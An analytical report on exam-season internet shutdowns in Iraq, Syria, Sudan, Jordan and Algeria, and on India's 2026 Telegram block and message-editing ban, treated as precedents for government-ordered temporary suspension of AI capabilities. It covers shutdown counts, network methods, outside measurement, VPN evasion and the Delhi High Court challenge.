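# What exam-season internet shutdowns reveal about mandated temporary AI capability suspension

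## Exam shutdowns and what suspending an AI capability means

Several governments cut internet access or block messaging apps for part of the day when students sit national exams. They want to stop papers from leaking and candidates from getting answers from outside. Iraq has done this repeatedly since at least 2015, according to *Tell governments* (2026), a campaign page by the digital rights organisation Access Now.

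Iraq shut down internet access again on Wednesday 20 May 2026, from 6:00 to 7:30 in the morning, except in the autonomous Kurdistan Region. It was the first day of the middle school finals. More than 900,000 students were due to sit the exams in over 7,000 centres, and the cabinet had approved the cut only the day before, according to 964media's *90-minute internet shutdown approved for exams as new minister proposes alternatives*. The Internet Society (2026), a nonprofit, listed the cut in its public log of shutdowns as the first of a series expected on exam days until 14 June. Measurements by Cloudflare, a company that delivers websites to users worldwide, and by IODA, an outage monitor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, showed a fall in traffic on Iraqi networks that morning.

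The communications minister, Mustafa Sanad, confirmed the cut in a video and promised to make such cuts unnecessary. He explained that Iraq distributes its exams centrally, so the questions have to reach thousands of schools before candidates see them. Under the proposal, as 964media described it, the communications ministry would prepare a bank of 4,000 to 5,000 questions. At 7 a.m. the education minister would press a button, and a randomly chosen paper would print in every school at once. Because no paper would exist before then, none could leak, and there would be no reason to cut the network at 6 a.m.

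An *internet shutdown* is a deliberate disruption of internet access, or of particular services, for a population or area. The definition used by #KeepItOn, the coalition that campaigns against shutdowns, also covers making a network "effectively unusable", so severe slowing counts. An *exam shutdown* is an internet shutdown that a government orders to stop exam papers leaking or candidates getting outside help. An *AI capability suspension* is narrower. It makes an AI system unable to do a specified kind of task, or makes it refuse to, for a fixed time. Chinese AI companies have done this since 2025 by switching off photo-based question solving during the gaokao, the national university entrance exam.

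### Leaked papers and outside help

In a leak, someone who handles the paper before the exam photographs and shares it, so candidates arrive knowing the questions. The risk lasts from when the paper leaves safe storage until the candidates are in their seats. With outside help, a candidate gets a question out of the hall during the exam and receives an answer. That risk begins when the candidate sees the paper and lasts until the exam ends.

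The hours of a shutdown therefore give a fair idea of what it can prevent. Iraq's 90-minute shutdowns in the early morning are suited to stopping leaks, as were Jordan's restrictions on messaging apps in 2025, which lasted about 90 minutes a day just before exams began (Access Now, 2025). Algeria blocks messaging apps during exam hours, which is suited to stopping outside help. Sudan's cuts in April 2026 ran from 13:45 to 17:15 on exam days, and Ohlsen (2026), in *Natural disasters and government interference*, a quarterly review for Cloudflare, found that these hours matched the exam's. Syria's cut covered more of the morning, from 6:00 to 11:00 on the first day of high school exams in 2024 (Internet Society, 2024).

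Officials often claim that exam shutdowns prevent more than their hours allow. Iraq's education ministry cites both question leaks and electronic cheating as reasons for its shutdowns, according to Shafaq News' *Iraq’s reduced internet shutdown during exams sparks debate over effectiveness* (2026), but a shutdown that ends at 7:30 cannot block a message that a candidate sends at nine. The Kurdistan Region's transport and communications ministry likewise presented its 2026 cuts as a measure against cheating, though they ran only from 6:30 to 7:30 on five exam days, according to Salar's *Internet Services to Be Suspended During Grade 12 Examination Days* (2026).

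Governments also have more room to shorten a shutdown meant to stop leaks than one meant to stop outside help. Iraq announced a two-hour daily shutdown in August 2025, then reduced it to 90 minutes. By the second round of middle school exams in August 2026, it lasted 50 minutes, from 6:20 to 7:10, according to the Internet Society (2026). A shutdown against leaks can shrink like this whenever papers reach schools faster, but one against outside help has to last nearly as long as the exam, or candidates will be connected while they write.

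Neither danger depends entirely on the internet. Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) points to ordinary phone calls through hidden earpieces, and to Bluetooth and Wi-Fi links that may work without an internet connection. Critics in Iraq told Shafaq News that the root problem is weak oversight and leaks from inside official institutions. If they are right, shutting down the internet slows the spread of a stolen paper but doesn't prevent the theft.

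An AI system that solves photographed questions can replace the helper outside the exam hall, so suspending it is most useful while candidates are writing. Suspension would do much less to stop leaks, because stolen papers travel by messaging app. A candidate who gets one the night before can also have it solved before an exam-hours suspension starts.

### Network, app or function

Governments can order a suspension at three levels. A network-level suspension cuts off all or most internet access for everyone in an area. In April 2026, the mobile operator MTN Sudan told customers that it would suspend service every afternoon of the exam period except Fridays, with an exemption for banking, according to a notice reproduced by the Internet Society. Such exemptions are common. The Kurdistan Region's 2026 exemptions included banks, cash machines, international airports and smart electricity meters.

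An *app block* makes one service unreachable while the rest of the network keeps working. In 2025, for example, Kenyan authorities blocked Telegram during the national secondary school exams for the third year in a row, according to *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, Access Now's annual report on shutdowns by Rosson and Anthonio.

A *feature suspension* is narrower still. The *provider*, the company that runs a service or model and can change what it does, switches off one function of its own service for a fixed time. Under the gaokao measure, for example, the photo solver stops working but the rest of the chatbot stays available.

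A narrower suspension affects fewer people who had no intention of misusing what they lose, and it also changes which companies the government depends on. Telecom operators can cut a network or block an app without the app owner's help, and they usually hold licences from the government that gives the order. Switching off one function inside an app normally requires the cooperation of the provider, which may be a foreign company with no office in the country.

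Real cases don't always fit a single level. Jordan's 2025 restriction targeted nine messaging apps, but the authorities enforced it by cutting service from a few cell towers near exam centres, while calls and text messages still worked. Syria announced in the same year that it would cut mobile networks but not landline internet, yet the Internet Society (2025) measured a considerable fall in national traffic during the announced 45 minutes on 24 June.

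### How many exam shutdowns there are

The #NoExamShutdown campaign, run by the digital rights groups Access Now, the Internet Society and SMEX, tracked 75 exam shutdowns in 2023 and 83 in 2024. Iraq had 46 of the 2024 shutdowns, down from 55 the year before, according to *Iraq and Syria Account for 85 Percent of Exam-Related Internet Shutdowns* (Kreitem, 2025). The two countries' combined 85% share implies about 25 for Syria, up from 11 in 2023. Mauritania joined the list for the first time in 2024.

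Access Now counted 51 exam-related internet shutdowns in Iraq between late May and mid-September 2025, of which 35 were nationwide and 16 regional. It also counted 11 in Syria and 4 in Sudan. The link to exams is less certain in Sudan, where exams ran from 29 June to 10 July but the shutdowns began only on 7 July, and the government never acknowledged them.

Access Now's annual report for the same year lists only six exam shutdowns for Iraq because its annual dataset counts one shutdown per exam period. The organisation reasons that this roughly matches the number of times the authorities decide to start cutting access. Rosson and Anthonio note that Iraq's six shutdowns include 36 nationwide disruptions and 16 in the Kurdistan Region, one more in total than Access Now's earlier figure. Under this rule, the worldwide total is 11 shutdowns in six countries, with six in Iraq and one each in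 Algeria, Jordan, Kenya, Sudan and Syria, where 11 separate cuts count as one.

How common exam shutdowns look depends on the counting rule. Under Access Now's rule, exams account for 11 of at least 313 shutdowns worldwide in 2025, under 4%. The Internet Society logs individual cuts, and in *It's Exam Season in Sudan, and That Means Internet Shutdowns*, Mitchell (2026) calls exams the main reason for the shutdowns the organization has tracked globally since 2023. Both descriptions are reasonable. Counting exam periods better shows how often a government chooses this policy, while the number of individual cuts is a better measure of how often operators carried it out and the public lost internet access.

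Counts of single disruptions can also be unreliable, partly because an announced cut may not happen. Iraq was expected to cut the network on a vocational exam day in late June 2026, but the Internet Society (2026) found no substantial drop in traffic. Its entry gives the date as "July 28", apparently a mistake for 28 June, which Ohlsen lists as a day with a confirmed shutdown. Very local restrictions such as Jordan's are also hard to detect from outside. Rechecking the records can change the totals too. An audit of the Internet Society's dataset counted 85 disruptions in 2024 and 59 in 2025, compared with 17 in 2019. The 2025 figure is below the 66 that Access Now found in Iraq, Syria and Sudan alone. Given differences this large, a change of a few cases from one year to the next is weak evidence of a trend, but the rise since 2019 is far too large to be explained by record-keeping.

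The 2026 figures are partial and come from Cloudflare. Ohlsen listed ten exam shutdowns in Sudan in April and three in Iraq in June. *Cloudflare records 49 global internet disruptions in Q3* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported 18 exam shutdowns in Iraq from July to September, out of 19 government-directed shutdowns that Cloudflare recorded worldwide. The spring figure for Iraq is too low because Ohlsen's review covers only notable disruptions and omits the cut of 20 May, which was visible in Cloudflare's own traffic data. Syria may have few or no exam shutdowns in 2026, because its communications ministry decided not to interrupt service during the high school exams, according to *The start of the 2026 high school exams* (2026), a statement by the Syrian Future Movement, a political movement that welcomed the decision.

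The table puts the main totals side by side. The 2024 exam-period figure comes from Access Now's *Tell MENA authorities*, an earlier campaign page.

| Period | Exam shutdowns | Scope | What counts as one | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 75 | All tracked countries | Single disruption | Kreitem |
| 2024 | 83 | All tracked countries | Single disruption | Kreitem |
| 2024 | 85 | All tracked countries | Logged event, after audit | Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre |
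| 2024 | At least 16 | Seven countries | Exam period | Access Now |
| 2025 | 66 | Iraq, Syria, Sudan | Single disruption | Access Now |
| 2025 | 59 | All tracked countries | Logged event, after audit | Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre |
| 2025 | 11 | Six countries | Exam period | Rosson and Anthonio |
| April–September 2026 | 31 (incomplete) | Iraq, Sudan | Single disruption | Ohlsen; Lagonsin |

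### What these cases have to do with AI

Suppose a government wanted every major AI company to stop offering some capability at the same time, for a few hours or days. Almost nobody has tried this, and exam shutdowns are among the closest precedents. They are short, usually lasting between 50 minutes and five hours. They follow a published timetable, so outsiders can compare what the government announced with what happened to traffic. The same governments repeat them year after year, which gives companies, students and critics time to adapt. A ministry or cabinet orders them, and private companies have to carry them out whether or not they agree. A government-ordered AI suspension would share all of these features, although what gets switched off is quite different.

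The cases can be compared on four measures. *Feasibility* is whether the companies that receive an order can carry it out on time, and whether they do. For AI, this depends heavily on who controls the model. A provider can suspend a feature or withdraw a whole model from its own service, but nobody can do the same to existing copies of an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

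*Leakage* is the share of the targeted use that continues during a suspension, for any reason. (The term does not refer to leaked exam papers.) Some leakage is *evasion*, or reaching the suspended service by another route, such as a VPN that sends traffic through a server in another country. Some is *substitution*, or using a different service that does the same job. During Sudan's cuts in April 2026, traffic on local networks fell while traffic over the satellite internet service Starlink continued. Mitchell notes that Starlink is Sudan's second-largest internet provider by market share, although it is not legally available there.

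The *cost* of a suspension is the loss to people it did not target. Part of it is *overblocking*, which means refusing legitimate use because it resembles the targeted use or shares a channel with it. A shopkeeper in Baghdad can't reach a supplier at seven in the morning because the message would travel over the same internet as a leaked exam paper. A younger pupil who photographs homework during the gaokao is refused help because the request resembles a candidate's attempt to cheat.

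*Political durability* is whether a measure survives repetition, protest, court challenge and changes of government. A temporary measure can fail this test by ending early or by never ending. Of all the shutdowns, for any purpose, in the Internet Society's records for 2019 to 2025, 70.8% lasted a day or less. The Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre found that many blocks on particular services are also brief, but those still in force had a median duration of more than 900 days.

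## How governments cut a whole network for an exam

In Iraq, an order to cut the internet for an exam starts with the exam timetable. The government's timetable for the middle school finals that began on 20 May 2026 listed eight exams (Internet Society, 2026). Eight vocational school exams followed between 13 June and 4 July, with cuts at the same hours as for the middle schools (Internet Society, 2026).

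In Iraq, the education ministry requests the cut and the communications ministry announces it, but the cabinet makes the final decision. In 2023 the communications ministry refused a request, but the education ministry challenged the refusal and got approval from the cabinet, known as the Council of Ministers (Kreitem, *Iraq to Shutdown Internet During 2025 Exam Period*, 2025). That September, the communications ministry's spokesman announced a cut from 4:00 to 7:00 on the cabinet's instructions and said he hoped the education ministry would find alternatives (Shafaq News, *Temporary internet service interruption in Iraq following cabinet directive*, 2023).

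Much the same happened in 2026. According to 964media, the cabinet approved that year's cuts a few days after Mustafa Sanad became communications minister. He had already pledged to develop a technical alternative, but he still announced the cuts.

The public gets little warning. The ministry issued its notice on 19 May in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and in the last two of those years the first cut came the next morning. In 2024 the notice came out a day before the education ministry posted the exam schedule, according to Cloudflare's *Exam-ining recent Internet shutdowns in Syria, Iraq, and Algeria* (2024).

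The instruction to operators is the hardest step to see from outside, and the best public evidence of it dates from May 2016. That month, an Iraqi internet provider warned its customers of a cut the following morning, citing instructions from the communications ministry and the state telecoms company, ITPC, according to IBTimes UK's *Iraq shuts down internet nationwide to prevent exam cheating* (2016). ITPC itself would shut "all the Circuits" from 5:00 to 8:00, so the provider apparently did not have to switch anything off itself.

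More recent evidence shows which networks went down, but not who shut them off. *Shutdown season* (Belson, 2025) lists Earthlink, Asiacell, Zainas, Halasat and HulumTele among the networks affected in the summer of 2025. The Kurdistan Region's government imposed separate cuts on Wednesdays and Sundays through four other networks.

No one has to make a new decision to restore service, because the notice sets when the cut ends as well as when it starts. On 20 May 2025, Cloudflare and IODA recorded a drop in traffic from 6:00 to 8:00, exactly the hours the ministry had announced the day before.

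### Why Iraq's cut ends before the exam

From May to July 2026, Iraq cut the network from 6:00 to 7:30 on exam days. For the second round of 15 middle school exams, from 26 August to 12 September, it cut the network only from 6:20 to 7:10, according to the Internet Society (2026). Both windows cover the time when staff carry the papers from guarded storage to the exam centres and a leak can still reach candidates before the exam. Even the longer 2025 cut, from 6:00 to 8:00, came an hour before exams started, according to Kreitem.

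The government's plan for replacing the cuts supports this explanation. On 22 June 2026 the education and communications ministers discussed Sanad's proposal to print papers in every exam centre at 7:00. According to the Iraqi news agency وكالة نون الخبرية's *التربية والاتصالات تبحثان اعتماد منظومة رقمية لتوزيع الأسئلة الامتحانية دون قطع الإنترنت* (2026), they expected this to reduce the work of storing, guarding and moving envelopes, and to let the internet stay on. Printing the papers later would not stop candidates from getting help during the exam, so it can only replace a cut that protects the papers during delivery. Ohlsen's description of the Iraqi cuts as scheduled around exam hours fits Sudan's afternoon cuts much better than Iraq's.

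Syria guarded its exam papers in 2026 without cutting the network. On the morning of 6 June, before the secondary school exams began, police and internal security units secured the transport of question papers to centres across the country, according to *تأمين نقل الأسئلة إلى المراكز بالمحافظات مع انطلاق امتحانات الشهادة الثانوية العامة* (2026) from the state news agency, SANA.

### What operators switch off

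The internet consists of many separately run networks, which engineers call autonomous systems. Each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can deliver data to. These announcements, or *routes*, spread from network to network, so that data sent from anywhere in the world can reach those addresses. To cut a country off, operators can withdraw the routes, or leave them in place and discard the data. They can also cut off only mobile users, or interfere with particular apps.

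Syria withdrew its routes in 2024. Only two autonomous systems in the country announced any addresses, and both belonged to Syrian Telecom, so one company could take Syria offline. During each cut, the number of address blocks the company announced fell to zero or nearly zero.

During the Syrian shutdown, data could still leave the country, but replies had no route back. Cloudflare could see this in the traffic to its DNS resolver, a service that looks up the numerical address behind a name such as facebook.com. Devices in Syria sent lookups, got no answer and tried again, so the number of lookups rose. A browser and a website have to exchange several messages before any content moves, so web traffic fell to zero and the effect on users was the same as a complete cut.

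Iraq left most of its routes in place during its 2024 shutdowns. Traffic fell by around 87% in each one, but announced address space fell by about 20–25% in several and by closer to 2% in a few others. Data apparently couldn't leave the affected networks. Cloudflare could not determine exactly how operators stopped it, but thought they might be combining several techniques, such as blocking certain addresses, ending connections after reading the site's name, or refusing to look up site names.

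Iraq also has far more networks to coordinate than Syria, with over 150 autonomous systems. In addition to the five large ones it charted, Cloudflare found more than 30 that lost all their traffic, and several of those connect through the large ones. The government may not need each company's help, either. Cloudflare pointed to an internet exchange and a state company associated with the communications ministry as places where a block would disrupt many providers at once.

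The Iraqi cut was still incomplete, partly because the Kurdish networks follow a separate schedule. It seems to have been patchier in earlier years. NetBlocks (2019), an internet monitoring group, reported that on 26 June 2019 connectivity fell below 50% at several providers, including Earthlink, with significant disruption in Baghdad but none in some other cities.

Sudan's cuts depend on a few operators. The Internet Society (2025) reports that a cut in July 2025 was nearly total on Sudatel, MTN and Zain, which together served 97% of the country's internet users. Cloudflare's *Online outages* (2025) instead reports near-complete outages on the mobile networks and only partial ones at Sudatel. The 2025 cuts therefore mainly affected mobile users, but in 2026 traffic fell on all the local providers in Cloudflare's data.

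Sudan's operators can now cut off a smaller share of users. Starlink grew from nothing to 27% of the Sudanese market between April 2025 and March 2026, according to Mitchell, and it kept working during the April 2026 cuts.

In 2025, Syria tried cutting only mobile networks. The government promised to interrupt mobile service only near exam centres, within the "narrowest possible geographical and timeframe", while students were in the exam halls. The first cuts, on 21, 24 and 29 June, lasted from 8:15 to 9:00. Belson reported only a partial drop in announced addresses, because landlines stayed connected. But national traffic fell considerably on 24 June, which suggests that cutting service near exam centres can affect a much wider area when a country has exam centres almost everywhere.

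Jordan has tried for much longer to limit its restrictions to the area around exam halls. Every year from 2015 to 2022, the government told internet providers to block messaging apps near the halls during the national secondary school exams, according to Access Now's *Why #NoExamShutdown should be every country’s class motto* (2024). The government skipped 2023 and resumed in 2024. In 2025, it cut service from a few cell towers near exam centres. A tower covers a small area but serves everyone in range, including people who live or work next to a school.

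Algeria keeps the network running and interferes with particular services. During the school-leaving exams of 9–13 June 2024, Cloudflare saw two disruptions a day, one starting at 8:00 and the other between 14:00 and 14:30. Routes barely changed, but many connections opened normally and then broke off before any content arrived. Filtering equipment on the network can cause this by detecting traffic to a blocked service and forcing the connection to close.

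Algeria's filtering was less precise than the term "app block" suggests. Users who ran tests with software from OONI, a project that measures censorship, found signs of blocking on WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal and Facebook Messenger, and also on Google search, YouTube and Gmail. Cloudflare's DNS resolver and some websites that use Cloudflare also seemed to be disrupted.

The table compares the methods by how many companies have to act, how fast the cut takes hold and how precise it is.

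| Method | Example | Who has to act | Speed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing routes | Syria, 2024 | One company | Traffic at zero during scheduled hours | None: whole country |
| Discarding traffic | Iraq, 2024–2026 | Dozens of networks, or a few shared junctions | Starts at the announced hour | Low: most users outside Kurdistan |
| Suspending service at the main operators | Sudan, 2025–2026 | Three large operators | Starts at the announced minute | Low: banking exempt in 2026 |
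| Cutting mobile networks | Syria, 2025 | Mobile operators | Starts at the announced minute | Medium: landlines exempt |
| Switching off cell towers | Jordan, 2025 | Operators of the chosen towers | Hard to measure from outside | High by area, low by user |
| Filtering apps | Algeria, 2024 | Providers with filtering equipment | Starts close to exam hours | Medium: also hits unrelated services |

The main trade-off between the methods is simplicity versus precision. Syrian Telecom could withdraw its routes without knowing what its customers were doing online. Filtering in Algeria requires operators to maintain an accurate list of targets and use equipment that can distinguish one service from another. The methods differ little in speed because governments set the hours in advance, which gives operators time to prepare.

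### How outsiders check that a cut happened

Cloudflare counts the requests that reach its servers from each country and network, which shows fairly directly what people can do online. IODA combines route announcements with addresses' responses to its probes and the stray background traffic that connected devices send out. Some organisations also keep archives of route announcements going back years. These sources detect national cuts well but very local ones poorly, and Access Now notes that current tools can hardly confirm a block around a single exam hall.

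A drop in traffic also isn't enough to identify its cause. Ohlsen found that a power cut in Tanzania in June 2026 looked nearly identical in the data to the country's deliberate election blackout of October 2025. An outage in Syria on 10 June 2025 produced the same rise in DNS lookups as the earlier exam shutdowns, but Belson found no other sign that anyone had ordered it. For Sudan in July 2025, Cloudflare inferred an exam shutdown from the timing, the repetition and the country's past behaviour. Official notices and exam timetables are therefore almost as important as the measurements.

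Route data alone can miss a national shutdown. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) examined two shutdowns unrelated to exams, one from 8 to 25 January 2026 and the other for 86 days, from 1 March to 26 May. Throughout both, 80–88% of Iran's address blocks stayed announced, as in the study's snapshots of the 2022 shutdown. This is roughly the normal level, because Iran doesn't announce the rest to the world even when the network is up. In the November 2019 shutdown, however, the share fell from 85.1% to 54.7%.

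Iran's domestic operators connect to the outside world through a single company, the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company. In 2019 some routes disappeared along with the traffic, but in 2026 the company discarded traffic at the international gateway and left the route announcements alone. Anyone watching only the routes would have concluded that Iran was online.

To see what was getting through, Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka tried to connect to one address in each of 4,417 announced blocks from servers in Istanbul, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Singapore and New York. In April, about 97% of the attempts got no response. On 26 May, the day Iran restored access, the share of blocks they could reach rose from about 2% to about 10.5%, and the rise was almost identical from all five cities. The share of announced blocks changed by only 0.2 percentage points.

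A lack of response from one address is weak evidence, since the address may be unused or behind a firewall. The probes also could not identify which equipment discarded the traffic, so 10.5% is not an estimate of how much of Iran had reconnected. The simultaneous change and the speed with which separately run networks collapsed together in January are much better evidence of central control. In that collapse, state, commercial and mobile operators each lost between 94% and 99% of the devices visible from outside.

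Other data gave the opposite false impression, that the shutdowns had left Iran far better connected. Each time service was restored, Censys, a service that scans the internet for devices, listed about 3.6 times as many in Iran as before the first shutdown, but most of them didn't exist. Equipment at the gateway was sending identical empty replies on behalf of millions of addresses, including some that cannot belong to any device.

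The Iranian results matter for exam shutdowns because Iraq also stops traffic while leaving most routes announced. Route monitoring would have shown very little on mornings when Iraq's announced address space fell by only about 2%. Daily scans are also unsuitable, because Censys can keep listing a device for up to 72 hours after it stops responding, and Iraq's latest cuts lasted 50 minutes. Continuous traffic data is the most useful evidence for cuts this short.

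### Few operators, one regulator, a public schedule

Governments can easily cut a whole network mainly because so few companies have to cooperate. Syria needed only one company's cooperation in 2024, and Sudan's three main operators served nearly every user in 2025. Iraq has many more networks, but they share a few large suppliers and junctions. The number of small providers matters much less once the state controls the points where domestic networks connect to the rest of the world.

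The companies also need the state's permission to operate. In November 2026, Iraq's Communications and Media Commission shut down Korek Telecom's main exchanges and suspended its coverage in 14 governorates, according to Lee (2026), in *Korek Telecom Network Suspended in 14 Provinces*. The dispute was over the company's contractual obligations, not exams. But Korek had also carried out the Kurdish exam cuts in 2025, along with other networks, and operators know that a regulator with this power could do the same to a company that ignored a shutdown order.

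The exam timetable simplifies most of the remaining coordination because it fixes the dates weeks ahead. The government can approve a whole season of cuts at once, and operators can schedule the work like routine maintenance. In Sudan, the authorities didn't have to address the public themselves. The Internet Society reported that by the second day of the April 2026 cuts, the government had made no announcement and the public notice had come from MTN, which cited the cabinet's directives.

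## India's order to block Telegram and disable message editing

On 16 June 2026, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology gave internet providers one hour to block the messaging app Telegram nationwide until 22 June. Operators in Iraq, by contrast, can plan for an exam shutdown weeks ahead. The ministry also told Telegram to switch off message editing until 30 June. The providers could block the app without Telegram's help, but only Telegram could suspend the editing feature.

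### The cancelled exam and the fake leaks

The order concerned NEET UG, India's entrance exam for undergraduate medical and dental courses. Candidates sat it on 3 May, and allegations soon followed that the paper had leaked. On 12 May the National Testing Agency (NTA), which runs the exam, cancelled it and announced a retest for 21 June, according to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates (2026). About 2.2 million candidates were due to take it.

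Fraudsters on Telegram then offered to sell the new paper. On channels with names such as "PAPER LEAKED NEET", they asked families for between a few thousand and several hundred thousand rupees, according to the ministry's final order, reproduced in the Delhi High Court's *Telegram FZ LLC & Anr. versus Union of India & Ors* (2026). Police in Ahmedabad arrested members of a gang that ran eight channels and had moved about 15 million rupees through fraudulent bank accounts. The channels, groups and bots that the NTA had identified had a combined reach of nearly 146,000 accounts, according to a government affidavit quoted by Telangana Today (2026).

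The sellers apparently had no real paper. *India's Telegram Ban Was Temporary. The Power Behind It Is Not* (Gupta, 2026) reports that the NTA's director general, Abhishek Singh, said the retest had not leaked and there were only fake messages spreading panic. The ministry was therefore mainly trying to stop fraud and rumours, whereas Iraq cuts its network to protect a genuine paper on its way to schools.

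Message editing could let fraudsters fake a leak after the exam. Someone posts a harmless message beforehand, then edits it once the exam is over to insert the real question paper, as Free Press Journal (2026) explained. The message keeps its original time, so the paper appears to have circulated before the exam. This also explains why the block and the editing ban ended on different dates. Nobody will pay for a paper after the exam, so the block could end the next day. Backdating becomes possible only once the paper is public, so the ministry kept the editing ban for nine days after the retest.

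Experts disagreed about how convincing such a fake would be. V. Kamakoti, the director of the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, demonstrated replacing one PDF with another while keeping the original time, but did not reveal the method. Manindra Agrawal, the director of IIT Kanpur, said that users could edit a Telegram post without leaving a trace. Two teenagers who had recently exposed problems with the marking of school exams disputed this. According to Gupta, one posted the code that records the time of an edit and the other posted a screenshot of a message marked "edited". On 16 June, Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov, partly conceded that such fakes could be convincing when he said the company was making the label more visible "to prevent backdating scams". A clearer label would have been much milder than a ban on editing, but Telegram told the government that the change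 would take some time.

### What the ministry ordered

The NTA first complained to the ministry on 21 May, and officials met Telegram on 3 June. On 9 June the ministry sent the company 1,300 links, and Telegram said it disabled 900 of them. A week later the ministry used the emergency procedure under Section 69A of the Information Technology Act, which lets the central government block public access to "any information" on grounds that include public order. The penalty for disobeying is a fine and up to seven years in prison.

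The ministry gave Telegram one hour from receipt of the order to make itself unavailable in India. It told the telecoms department to instruct internet providers and app stores to block the app within an hour too. An official had to put the case before a review committee within 48 hours. The ministry told recipients to keep the order confidential, although the NTA announced the ban the same day.

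Under the emergency procedure, Telegram got a hearing only after the block. The committee heard the company on 17 June and unanimously recommended keeping both measures, and the ministry confirmed them on 18 June.

The ministry justified blocking the whole app by arguing that removing individual channels had failed. Operators kept backup channels and spare accounts ready to redirect subscribers as soon as a channel disappeared. Yet the NTA's statement of 16 June, reproduced by TaxGuru (2026), praised the government's removal work as "continuous, prompt and substantive". That praise seems at odds with the ministry's claim, made the same day, that this approach was exhausted, although officials may well have been removing channels quickly while new ones kept appearing.

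### Uneven enforcement and disruption abroad

Some users in India could still open Telegram in the first hours of the block, Free Press Journal reported. Google removed the app from its store on 16 June and Apple followed later, according to HDFC Sky (2026). Removing an app from a store stops new installations but doesn't delete existing copies, so the block depended mostly on internet providers.

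Internet providers blocked Telegram in different ways. *India blocked Telegram during exams* (Xynou and Filastò, 2026) analyses tests that volunteers ran with OONI's software on more than 70 Indian networks. Test failures jumped on 16 June. Reliance Jio and two other providers returned false addresses to anyone looking up telegram.org. On other networks, connections to Telegram's real addresses failed. Vodafone Idea and Tatanet let the connection open but broke it when the device tried to set up encryption.

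Telegram is unusually easy to block by IP address because it has its own address ranges, as the network engineer Bhatia (2026) noted in *Telegram prefixes hijack by Rcom AS18101*. An operator can discard all traffic to those addresses without affecting unrelated websites. But the way one operator, Rcom, did this disrupted Telegram in other countries.

At 12:47 Indian time on 16 June, Rcom began announcing that it could deliver data to Telegram's addresses, apparently to attract the traffic and discard it. The announcement spread beyond India, and some foreign networks began sending Telegram's traffic to Rcom. Telegram responded by announcing smaller blocks of addresses within the same ranges, because networks prefer the more specific route. This worked briefly, but at 21:44 Rcom started announcing the smaller blocks too, and Telegram lost traffic again until Rcom withdrew those announcements.

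Madory (2026) reconstructed these events in *When Local Blocks Go Global*, written for Kentik, a network monitoring company. Only 1.6% of Kentik's routing sources received the false route to one of the affected address blocks, probably because many international carriers check whether a network is entitled to announce a block. Madory concluded that Rcom meant to divert the traffic but probably not to affect other countries. The second round of announcements makes an innocent configuration error very unlikely.

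Durov accused Reliance of sabotaging Telegram's global access and suggested it may have lobbied for the ban together with WhatsApp, a rival app. Reliance Jio denied any involvement in the routing incident, according to Business Today (2026). The routing data support Jio's denial, because the network responsible was Rcom (formerly Reliance Communications), a separate company.

The ministry did not extend the block. Telegram began working again for some users early on 23 June, Google restored the app by about noon, and Apple did so several hours later, according to ThePrint's *Telegram returns in India as temporary ban expires* (2026).

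There is much less evidence about the editing ban. Gizbot's *Telegram Ban Lifted in India* reported that editing was still off on 23 June but did not describe a test. OONI's software checks whether a device can reach Telegram, not whether a user can edit an old message. Telegram's lawyers told the court that the company had complied with the ministry's directions, but their only example was the removal of links. Anyone in India with a phone could have checked the editing function in a minute.

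### VPNs and other apps

The block was easy to evade. Outlook Business reported that its staff had used Telegram through a simple VPN during the ban. Telegram had told the government that it could not stop users from using VPNs this way.

The figures for VPN use come from Proton, which sells VPN subscriptions, and Appfigures, an app intelligence company. Proton supplied its own registration numbers, and TechRadar's *Massive VPN surge hits India as government blocks Telegram over exam fraud* (2026) cites the general manager of Proton VPN for the 150% rise. Appfigures supplied the download numbers, and its later figures appear in Telecom Live's *Triggered by Telegram curbs, VPN downloads hit 2026 high* (2026) and Digital Terminal's *India Sees 919,000 VPN Downloads in a Day After Telegram Restrictions*.

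| What rose in India | Change | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Proton VPN registrations per hour, evening of 16 June | Up 150% | Free Press Journal |
| Proton VPN registrations per day | Up 120% | Free Press Journal |
| Daily downloads of major VPN apps, 16 June | From 139,000 to 208,000 | Free Press Journal |
| Daily downloads of the top 100 VPN apps, 17 June | To 919,000, up 76% on 9–15 June | Telecom Live |
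| Signal downloads, Apple's App Store | Up 72% | Free Press Journal |
| Signal downloads, Google Play | Up 322% | Free Press Journal |
| Viber downloads, Apple's App Store | Up 216% | Free Press Journal |
| iMe downloads per day, Google Play, 16 June | From about 827 to 50,900 | Free Press Journal |
| Telegram X installations | To 350,764 | Digital Terminal |

Signal and Viber are different messaging services, so their growth suggests that people were replacing Telegram. Telegram X and iMe are alternative apps for using Telegram. Installing one would get around the removal of the main app from the stores, but not necessarily around a block on Telegram's addresses.

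None of these numbers gives the share of users who evaded the block. A 150% rise in registrations could mean a few thousand people or a few million, depending on how many normally register. The download counts are slightly more useful. Over 16 and 17 June, the top 100 VPN apps had roughly 520,000 more downloads than the average for 9–15 June would predict. If each came from a different Telegram user, that would be about 0.35% of Telegram's 150 million users in India. The real share could be much higher, because many people already had a VPN and others installed one later in the week. It could also be lower, because some people download several VPN apps.

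The size of the surge is uncertain too. Free Press Journal reported that Sensor Tower, another app intelligence company, found a 10% rise in downloads across the whole VPN category from 16 to 17 June. Appfigures' count for the top 100 apps rose by about 42% over the same two days. Both companies found an increase, but their figures differ too much to treat either as precise.

### The Delhi High Court case

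Telegram challenged the order in the Delhi High Court, where Justice Tejas Karia first heard the case on 17 June and ruled two days later. The company argued that Section 69A covers specific pieces of information, not an entire platform, and that the ministry had ignored the effect on more than 150 million users in India, including students and teachers who shared material for the same exam. It relied on *Anuradha Bhasin*, a 2020 Supreme Court ruling that requires the state to use the least restrictive measure available when it limits fundamental rights.

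The government replied that narrower measures were useless because Telegram's large public channels, automated accounts and usernames that hide phone numbers let a banned operator rebuild an audience almost immediately. Its lawyers argued that the legal power to block covers apps because the Act defines "information" to include software. They also stressed that the block was short and tied to one exam. The Solicitor General, Tushar Mehta, accepted that a permanent ban could raise concerns about proportionality.

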